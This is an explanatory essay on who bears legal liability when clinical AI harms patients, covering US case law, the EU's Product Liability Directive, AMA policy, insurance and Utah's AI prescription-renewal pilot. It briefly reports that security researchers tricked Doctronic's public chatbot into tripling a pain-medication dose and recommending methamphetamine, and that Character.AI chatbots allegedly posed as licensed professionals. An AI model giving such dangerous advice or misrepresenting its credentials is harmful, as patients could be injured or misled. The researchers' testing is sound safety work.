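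Suppose a developer reports that its software found 90% of brain bleeds in the developer's own tests. Before relying on the software, a hospital could run it on 100 old scans with known bleeds from its own scanners. If it found only 78, the hospital would know that the software did worse there than advertised. Continuing to use it without telling the radiologists would be strong evidence of negligence. A hospital that never ran the test would be harder to accuse of ignoring a known problem, but an injured patient's lawyer could ask why it skipped a check that takes a day or two.

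Michelle Mello, one of the researchers behind the case review, advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely and to record which model version and software package they use, according to Stanford HAI. That record can help a patient identify the right software to test or help a hospital show that a fault came with an update.

Hospitals have one advantage over developers because American courts usually treat hospitals as providers of services, not sellers of products. A patient must therefore prove negligence and can't rely on strict product liability. A hospital that builds its own AI from its own records also makes the decisions a developer would otherwise make, and it would have trouble blaming anyone else for the training data.

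### Claims against the developer

Claims about how software displays information are easier to pursue than claims about the model inside it. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, according to ACSH, the court found viable a claim that a defective user interface in drug-management software had misled doctors. Proving that claim did not require explaining a neural network. The same reasoning would apply to a mammography viewer that doesn't distinguish unanalysed scans from clear ones, because the patient could propose a simple label as the alternative design without a machine-learning expert.

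Makers are also more exposed to liability when nobody expects the doctor to find the fault. Medical Economics gives the example of Philips, which in 2021 recalled millions of breathing machines because the foam inside them could break down. Doctors had recommended the machines and managed the patients who used them, but the liability rested with Philips. No court would expect a doctor to open the machine and inspect the foam. Doctors are expected to check an AI assistant's output, however, so its maker can always argue that the doctor should have caught the error. The families of those killed in the 737 MAX crashes overcame a similar argument about the pilots, partly because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

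Decisions since 2025 have been more favourable to people suing AI companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot that she blamed for her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. Under that distinction, people could still sue over a bad interface or missing safeguards, but claims over a bad answer would be in doubt. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

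In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury held a developer partly liable even though a human was supervising its system. In 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in 2026.

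The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the company had told drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over, much as a medical developer tells doctors to use their own judgment. The parallel is imperfect because a car is plainly a product, drivers have no professional licence, and the victims had nothing to do with the car. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who thinks courts around the country are concluding that AI companies bear responsibility for their systems and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". Hogan Lovells' more cautious account is a better guide to software that advises a doctor, since there is still no comparable verdict on such software.

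### The European Union's new rules

European patients will soon find it easier to claim against the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Software already on sale stays under the old rules, though a later update that substantially changes it could bring it under the new ones.

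The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. Information itself is still not a product. The EU's Court of Justice also took this view under the old rules, when it rejected a claim by a woman who hurt her ankle by following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes.

Patients must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in several ways:

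- A patient who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
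- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The maker can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state removes that defence. It generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect came from an update it controlled.

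Two other provisions address the obstacles in American law. A maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. It also can't pay less because someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm, though it can try to recover part of the money from that person afterwards. A developer could still argue that its software was as safe as people were entitled to expect from a tool meant for trained doctors.

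The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A patient can therefore claim under it if the software missed their tumour, but a client cannot claim for losing a contract dispute after their lawyer relied on a false AI answer.

EU product liability law doesn't help a patient whose complaint is about the hospital's monitoring or the doctor's judgment. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Those claims therefore depend on each country's negligence law. Britain still has a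 version of the EU's 1985 product liability rules in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, and the Law Commission is reviewing them.

### What the American Medical Association wants

In 2023, the AMA adopted the principle that doctors' liability for AI should be limited. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, Curtis, an AMA lawyer, says liability should fall on "the person or entity best situated to manage the risks" but that the prevailing view puts it on any doctor who uses AI.

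On 29 October 2026 the association published a brief that applies the principle in more detail. It assigns liability according to who had the authority to make a decision, who had the relevant information and who could have prevented the harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives doctors, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities, and that it argues doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from AI harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the brief also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

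In the hypothetical radiologist's case, the three criteria would separate decisions that the law now tends to lump together. The developer chose the training images and knew how the software had performed in tests. The hospital chose the product, decided whether to require it and could have checked its results. The radiologist had authority over the reading of each scan. If she and the software both missed a tumour that a competent colleague would have seen, she would still be responsible for her own miss.

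The association's November policy goes further. According to Bettelheim, it asks for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Patients would bring claims against the maker or vendor, and possibly against a health system that required the product, instead of malpractice claims against the doctor. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for errors caused by AI that they made doctors use. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

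Most of the argument will be over the words "as intended". A developer can define the intended use to require the doctor to verify every output. A doctor who missed an error would then not have used the product as intended and would lose the shield. If lawmakers defined intended use loosely, a doctor who accepted a plainly absurd recommendation might keep the shield. The October criteria seem more workable because they depend on what each party could have known and done, which a court can determine without relying on the developer's instructions.

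### Hospitals, makers and patients

Hospitals partly share the doctors' interest in moving liability to developers. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, because opaque software makes flaws hard to identify. This conflicts with the AMA's wish to make hospitals responsible for tools they require. The hospitals' argument is fair for a flaw that appears only across hundreds of sites, because a developer can see it and a single hospital can't. It is weaker for a flaw caused by the hospital's own scanners or records.

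AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has concentrated on regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Makers could also reasonably argue that they don't examine the patient, can't see how a hospital configures their software, and would charge more if they insured every diagnosis made with it.

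The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain information about how their models work and where they fail. The professionals would keep their existing duty of care. The bill has not become law. The protection relies on professionals being able to catch a model's errors after reading a description of it, but trials of automation bias give little evidence that they can.

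Lawyers for injured patients have long opposed laws that limit or remove claims against doctors, and the AMA's shield would trouble them because claims against developers are harder to prove. A patient can usually find a doctor to testify about what another doctor should have done, but proving a defect in a model takes different experts, more money and the developer's records. Unless the new law also made the developer's fault easier to prove, a patient could lose a claim with reasonable prospects and be left with one that no lawyer would take.

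One advantage for patients of suing the developer is that many states limit damages in malpractice cases but not in product cases. In California in 2026, a patient can recover at most $470,000 from doctors for pain and suffering caused by a nonfatal injury.

### One injury of $2 million

In an invented case, a hospital requires its doctors to use software that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The software uses a laboratory result that is a week out of date, the doctor follows its recommendation, and the patient has a severe bleed. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

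- The patient's loss is $2 million.
- A fair allocation of fault would be 20% to the doctor, who could have looked up the date of the result, 30% to the hospital, which connected the software to its records badly, and 50% to the developer, whose software gave no warning that the result was old.
- Under the present rule, the claim against the developer fails because of its licence terms and doubt over whether the software is a product.
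- Under the AMA's rule, the doctor used the software as intended and is immune, and the patient can prove the case against the developer.

The result also depends on state law. Some states make every liable defendant responsible for the whole loss, and the defendants then divide it among themselves. Others make each defendant pay only its own share. The table assumes that a jury in those states can assign fault to a party that doesn't have to pay.

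| Rule | Doctor | Hospital | Developer | Patient left with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present, defendants liable for the whole loss | $800,000 | $1.2 million | $0 | $0 |
| Present, each liable only for its share | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $1 million |
| AMA, defendants liable for the whole loss | $0 | $750,000 | $1.25 million | $0 |
| AMA, each liable only for its share | $0 | $600,000 | $1 million | $400,000 |

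In the first row, the doctor and the hospital each pay twice what their share of the fault would justify. In the last row, a shield law that only protects the doctor would leave the patient without the doctor's 20% share, or $400,000. If the law moved that share to the other defendants, the patient would get the full amount. Under the EU's directive, the developer would owe the patient the entire loss and could then try to recover from the doctor and the hospital.

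These figures assume that the patient sues, and a lawyer may decide not to. American injury lawyers usually take about a third of the award, pay the costs of the case themselves and get them back only if they win. Suppose an ordinary malpractice suit has a 40% chance of success and costs $100,000, while a suit against the developer has a 15% chance and costs $400,000. A third of $2 million is about $667,000, so the lawyer's expected results are

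Malpractice suit: 0.40 × $667,000 − 0.60 × $100,000 ≈ $207,000

Suit against the developer: 0.15 × $667,000 − 0.85 × $400,000 ≈ −$240,000

If the hospital had not required the software and had done nothing wrong, the shield would leave the developer as the only defendant, and the lawyer would turn the case down because the chance of success would have to reach 37.5% to break even. Disclosing performance data, which the AMA also wants, would raise that chance somewhat. The European presumptions would probably raise it more, because they relieve the patient of the most expensive part of the proof.

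### What contracts do to the result

A contract between the hospital and the developer can undo a court's division of damages. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to reimburse the other for certain losses. If the hospital in the example had agreed to indemnify the developer for claims by patients, it would have to reimburse the developer's $1.25 million share under the AMA's rule, and so would pay the full $2 million. This is why the AMA objects to these clauses, which a stronger party can use to reverse the effect of a change in liability law.

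Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability to its customer at the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the patient sued only the hospital and won the full $2 million, and the hospital then claimed $1.25 million from the developer. If the hospital pays $150,000 a year for the software under such a contract, it could recover $150,000 and would bear the other $1.85 million.

Small practices usually have to accept a vendor's standard terms. The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) criticises terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It argues that vendors could acceptably disclaim everything when their software booked appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment, and that they should offer clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification. It also advises investors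 to ask how a company divides liability with clinicians, because a founder who can answer has thought about how the product might fail.

Large hospitals have more bargaining power. Mello advises them to use it now, while many vendors are competing to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data. A hospital could refuse to indemnify the vendor, ask for a higher cap on injury claims, and require the vendor to keep old versions of the software and supply its test results after an incident. The old versions and test results would also help a doctor who needs to show that the software misled her.

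### What insurance covers

Most American doctors have malpractice insurance, and a common policy pays up to $1 million per claim, which would cover the doctor's $800,000 in the example. AI would affect what the doctor personally pays only if the insurer refused to cover the claim because of it.

So far, malpractice insurers have mostly kept paying. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics in October 2025 that the insurer's policies had no AI exclusion and that it would defend a doctor, and potentially pay, if AI played a role in a claim. But she said some insurers were adding riders (policy amendments) for practices that rely heavily on AI. The riders often limit cover to FDA-approved uses and exclude experimental features. Under such a rider, a doctor who uses a general chatbot to help with a diagnosis could lack cover without realising it, because the FDA has not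 reviewed the chatbot for that purpose.

According to the same article, complete exclusions are uncommon in Europe, but insurers have begun to set lower payment limits, higher deductibles or extra conditions for unvalidated tools and for tools that doctors use outside their cleared purpose. These terms may affect hospitals sooner than new laws do. An insurer can ask for a hospital's validation results before it renews the policy, while a licensing board may never learn that the hospital skipped the test.

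Insurers of businesses have been quicker to exclude AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes outside medicine. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies usually exclude professional services already, so the Verisk wording matters less to a doctor than to a developer or another business whose software injures someone. A program that only marks suspicious areas on a mammogram may not count as generative AI, but one that drafts the report probably would.

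An AI exclusion added at renewal can remove a doctor's cover for earlier mistakes. Most American malpractice policies are "claims-made", which means that the insurer pays under the policy in force when the patient claims, not the one in force when the doctor made the mistake. Suppose a radiologist and her software miss a tumour in 2026, when her policy does not mention AI. Her insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal in 2027, and the patient sues in 2028. The insurer could refuse to pay for a mistake that she thought was covered. Doctors should therefore check each renewal for new exclusions and ask whether they apply to earlier work.

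An exclusion in the developer's policy can hurt the patient. If a small developer owes $1.25 million, has no insurance for AI claims and goes bankrupt, the patient has to collect from the hospital or go without compensation. The AMA's proposal to make AI companies carry insurance would address this if insurers were willing to sell it. Until a law requires such insurance, a hospital can ask for proof of cover, including the exclusions, before signing the contract.

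## Proposals to license the AI system itself

A medical board can discipline a doctor who relies on a faulty AI system, but it has no power over the company that built the system. Some doctors and policy groups therefore want governments to license the system, or the company that runs it. They focus mainly on autonomous AI, because no licensed person reviews each of its decisions.

### A licence modelled on a doctor's training

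In JAMA Internal Medicine, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues proposed a clinical licence for AI. A doctor passes exams, treats patients under supervision as a resident, practises within a specialty and renews the licence. An AI system would similarly work under supervision at first, keep to a defined scope and need its licence renewed.

The FDA authorises a device for a stated use. This works better for software that marks suspicious areas on a scan than for a language model, which can discuss any illness. Under a licence, a regulator would keep reviewing the system after launch and could withdraw the licence. The regulator could also justify examining a system far more thoroughly than it examines any one doctor, because the same system may treat a million patients.

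The comparison with a resident is weakest when the AI system is updated. A resident keeps what they learned at each stage, but an updated system may behave differently, so the cases it completed under supervision are evidence about an older version.

According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, Bressman's group accepts that such licensing would need new federal capabilities. Another group, led by Bergman, wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the federal health department. At least one bill in Congress would license AI to prescribe medicines. But individual states license doctors in the United States, and Utah was the first to authorise AI to renew prescriptions autonomously.

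### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the health technology company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

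The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests, and decides whether to renew. It must refer complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also request one. The approved list has more than 170 drugs. Many are low-risk, such as vitamin D, but others, such as the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, can do serious harm if the patient's health has changed.

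A doctor's involvement shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, so a patient harmed by a bad renewal in phase 3 could seek money from the company, even though the state has promised not to discipline the named prescriber. The agreement does not require insurance, but Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state offices that signed it. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance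 covering the AI.

The pilot went live in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 and that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the reviewing doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

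Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that security researchers had tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine. The researchers used the company's public chatbot, but Utah's version has some separate safeguards.

### The call to suspend it

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. They complained about how late they had learned of the agreement. According to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026), they argued that the board is best placed to judge whether a refill decision meets the standard of care. They also warned that patients who had no contact with a doctor could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

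The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials answered that the pilot was already safe because a doctor approved every renewal. They said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the state had no financial interest in the result, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to review the data.

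Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to Utah in May to support the board. In July, Public Citizen and ten other organisations wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards instead, urging it to press state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators had reviewed them further. They made these objections:

- Renewing a prescription takes judgment, because the patient's condition may have changed or a laboratory test may be overdue.
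- Doctors under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI proposes.
- There is little independent evidence that these systems are safe, and companies rely on simulations and their own studies.
- Injured patients may be unable to find out who is responsible or obtain the records they need.
- Officials who know technology should defer to medical boards on the practice of medicine.

The signatories asked boards to require a named clinician who meaningfully reviews each patient's circumstances, proof that clinicians sometimes override the AI, and preserved records.

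The state's April reply predates the July letter and covers only some of these points. Its main assurance is that a doctor approves every renewal, but that applies only to the first 250 patients. The criticism of the evidence is also fair. Doctronic's proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but treating a new complaint is different from deciding whether a five-year-old prescription is still right. Telehealth providers must usually keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The agreement exempts the AI from this duty, although Doctronic promises to log every decision.

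The best argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often careless. Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical contact. A system that asks eight sets of questions each time might catch more problems than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when considering whether the AI should need access to patients' health records.

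Utah has made a second agreement, with Legion Health. The State of Utah's slides *AI in Clinical Medicine* describe a work group that will advise the medical board on such systems. They also list gaps in regulation, including the lack of a clear boundary between a pilot, a deployment and an experiment.

### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants to replace such waivers with a permanent licence. Its model bill for state legislatures is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). Version 2.0 appeared in August, and version 2.1 followed on 25 September with the same main terms, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, posted the same proposal as a draft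 for its members under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*.

The licence would go to a company, not to a program or a person. Fully autonomous AI would always need one, but software that advises a doctor who makes the decision usually would not, so the radiologist's AI assistant in the hypothetical would be exempt.

Section 7 would give new companies a two-year provisional licence, which the state could shorten for a company that clearly met the benchmarks. The state could limit a company to certain areas, conditions or patient numbers, and could require doctors to check its first cases. But the limits on area and patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients with a doctor's referral who live in a shortage area, have several chronic illnesses or can't see a doctor soon enough. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary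 care doctors, so a cap on patient numbers there could have little effect.

Section 4 would give the state 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the application needed an ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would receive a provisional licence by swearing that it met the requirements. This licence would last at most 90 days, a limit that Nonalgorithmic's summary omits. The limit makes the provision less drastic, but an understaffed agency could still let a company treat patients for three months based only on its own sworn statement.

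Under section 7, the company's AI would have to match or beat "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty to get a full licence. Courts use similar words to judge a single decision, but a benchmark measures an average, which can hide poor results for some groups of patients. The act allows the state to test performance in these groups but doesn't require it. Companies would report on performance every year, and the state could suspend a licence if results got worse.

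Under section 8, a state would cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period unless the company was grossly negligent. Patients could still recover lost earnings and medical costs in full. The cap would hurt children and retired people most because they have little income to lose.

The act requires malpractice insurance similar to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients, and gives limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example. One software fault can injure many people, so claims could quickly exceed that total. Twenty injuries worth $500,000 each would come to $10 million.

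**The medical director (section 8).** Each company whose AI acts on patients would name a doctor to oversee its scope, safety rules and quality checks. The role alone would not make that doctor liable for the AI's outputs. The physician Azra Bihorac objects in Nonalgorithmic that this shields the only physician in the structure from liability. The protection is a little narrower than that, since a patient could presumably still sue a director who ignored a known fault. But the director would have no duty to look at any particular patient's case.

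**Limits on regulators (sections 3 and 8).** The governor would appoint all nine members of an advisory board, and six would have to approve any rule that significantly restricted AI providers. Four members could therefore block a rule, and four seats are reserved for experts in fields such as technology and health administration. No other licensing board could restrict doctors' reliance on a licensed AI provider. If a medical board found that doctors were approving an AI provider's work without reading it, the company could argue that the board had no power to act.

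Under the act, a licensed company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who reasonably relies on its service, and would owe them a professional duty of care. Patients would no longer need to prove that software is a product, or get past a contract that leaves the final decision to a doctor. The Cicero Institute argues that people already use unregulated health apps, and that a licensed and insured provider gives them more recourse. This is a good argument for the duty and the insurance, but not for the damages cap or the rule that lets four people block new restrictions.

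### Authorising a function

On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for AI that takes on clinical functions. Its principle is that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines it as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not as a licence to practise medicine. The association published its liability brief two weeks later.

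Authorising a function is more like granting hospital privileges than issuing a medical licence. An AI system might be allowed only to renew blood pressure drugs, as in Utah. Under the Cicero act, by contrast, a licensed company could do anything consistent with the specifications it had filed, and the state would presume that AI services were authorised unless data showed a specific risk. It would mostly be up to the state to prove that a new function was unsafe, whereas the AMA's approach requires the company to prove its safety.

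In November the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In March, AMA member Tyroch had gone further in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), proposing model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling licences for AI "providers". Such a law would have applied to the wrong body, because state boards issue licences and the Federation doesn't.

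Existing AMA policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, generally calls for a "qualified human" who can override AI in medical decisions. It defines this person as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. Few doctors who rely on AI have had to show that they still meet that definition.

The Federation of State Medical Boards set up its own workgroup in 2026 to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards. The workgroup builds on the 2024 guidance, which dealt mainly with doctors who use AI, and concentrates on systems that work with little or no supervision by a doctor. Its tasks include identifying the standard of care that should apply to AI tools.

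In December the Federation called for tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). It wants these systems to meet the same standards as doctors. The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them, and a state can overrule its board, as Utah already has.

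### Bans on unlicensed practice

Other states have applied to chatbots the old rule against practising a licensed profession without a licence or pretending to have one. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Congress has passed no significant law on AI in health care, so the rules vary by state.

The mildest laws forbid AI systems from falsely claiming to be licensed. A California law of 2025 bars them from implying that they are licensed health care providers and gives the licensing boards jurisdiction over violations, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots, which play characters, had posed as licensed health professionals. The company has long displayed notices that its characters are fictional. If a court accepted those notices as a defence, other companies could protect themselves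 simply by displaying similar ones.

Stricter laws forbid AI from doing the work. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks. Nevada passed a similar law that year. A California bill with the same name as the Illinois act was before the legislature in May 2026, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. Another California bill, AB 1979, would require clinics to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software advises them. The board's *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the state's nurses' association as the bill's sponsor and the board as a supporter.

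New York's S7263, which was before the state senate in early 2026, would go further by making a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice, legal as well as medical, that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue, and the owner could not avoid liability by telling them they were talking to a machine.

It is hard to decide when giving medical information becomes practising medicine. A chatbot may explain what a blood clot in the lung is, as an encyclopedia does, but telling a woman that her sore calf probably isn't a clot looks like diagnosis. A company that faced lawsuits over the second answer might block the first as well, and a patient who can't get an appointment would lose a useful warning. Banning chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a licence avoids this problem, but it doesn't address bad advice from a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor.

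### An AI law firm with named solicitors

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide legal services through AI. It drafts reminder letters and court forms to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Clients must approve each step. The system does not propose case law, which avoids the most common source of trouble for lawyers who use AI.

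The regulator did not need a new kind of licence, because it already authorises law firms as well as individual solicitors. Named solicitors remain answerable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the usual insurance, at least £3 million per claim for a limited company. Clients with complaints have the same rights as they would at any other firm.

This differs from the Cicero act mainly in that Garfield.Law's solicitors can lose their licences over the system's mistakes, which gives them a personal reason to limit what it does. But they can check only a limited amount of its output themselves. The firm began by checking every output and planned to move to sampling, as Utah plans to do. Mistakes in its work are also unusually easy to correct, since a mistaken letter about a £900 invoice is easier to put right than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner.

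### What discipline means for a company

Boards discipline doctors partly to protect patients and partly to deter other doctors. A company can pay a fine or lose its licence, but it can't feel disgrace, and its owners may be able to start another company. The Cicero act requires background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of a company, which would help a state recognise repeat offenders.

Suspension is harder to use against an AI provider than against a doctor. A suspended doctor might leave 2,000 patients to find someone else. If an AI provider had 500,000 patients, suspending it could do more harm than the fault did, so a regulator might hesitate. Regulators did ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but only after its second crash. The Cicero act requires each company to plan for closure, including handing over patients' data within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone to renew their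 prescriptions.

As a milder sanction, the regulator could return the system to an earlier phase, with a doctor approving every decision until the fault was fixed. This suits software better than people because one correction protects every patient the system treats, whereas retraining a doctor protects only that doctor's patients. The company would need enough doctors on call to resume the reviews.

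### Who explains a decision

When a patient complains, a medical board can ask the doctor what they noticed and why they chose a treatment. The doctor may misremember or give a self-serving account, but they have to answer. A licensed AI company could send a log of the conversation and its medical director, who probably never saw the case.

The Cicero act requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their software for two years, so that the state can rerun a decision. But the requirement exempts parts the company can't access, such as another firm's large language model. Many companies would build their service on such a model, so nobody would have to preserve the part that made the decision. Two years is also too short. The act makes companies insure against claims for a year longer than the state's time limit for malpractice suits, so the insurance could last longer than the saved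 copies.

A regulator could close most of this gap by licensing a system only if the company can preserve and rerun its exact version, and by requiring a named clinician to sign a written answer to each complaint. A rerun would show what the system does with the same facts, but not necessarily why.

### What evidence would earn a licence

A short record without serious errors is only weak evidence that a system rarely makes them. If a system makes serious errors at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n reviewed cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the error rate.

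| Reviewed renewals with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors that rate would cause in 100,000 renewals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 (Utah's phase 1, at one renewal each) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even if the first phase of Utah's plan turned up no errors, the system could still make one serious error in every 83 renewals. The plan is a reasonable way to catch gross failures early, but 1,250 patients are too few to show that a system is as safe as a good doctor at a task where serious harm is rare.

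Reviewing a sample of renewals afterward would also miss many serious errors. If the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 1 in 1,000, it makes 10 serious errors a month. Doctors who review a random 5% of renewals would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Sampling would work better if they reviewed more renewals of risky drugs and fewer of vitamins.

Utah tracks how often the reviewing doctor agrees with the AI, but this measure is imperfect because a doctor who sees the AI's decision first may simply accept it. A fairer test would have doctors decide a sample of requests without seeing the AI's answers, and have a panel judge the disagreements without knowing which answers were the AI's. It would also measure how often doctors make serious errors in renewals, which a regulator needs to know before it can say that a system matches them. Researchers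 independent of the company should run the test and plant some dangerous requests, such as one from a patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools in passing.

A licence earned this way would apply to one version, one function and the kinds of patients in the test. After a significant update, the company could rerun the stored requests within hours, which is much easier than re-examining a profession.
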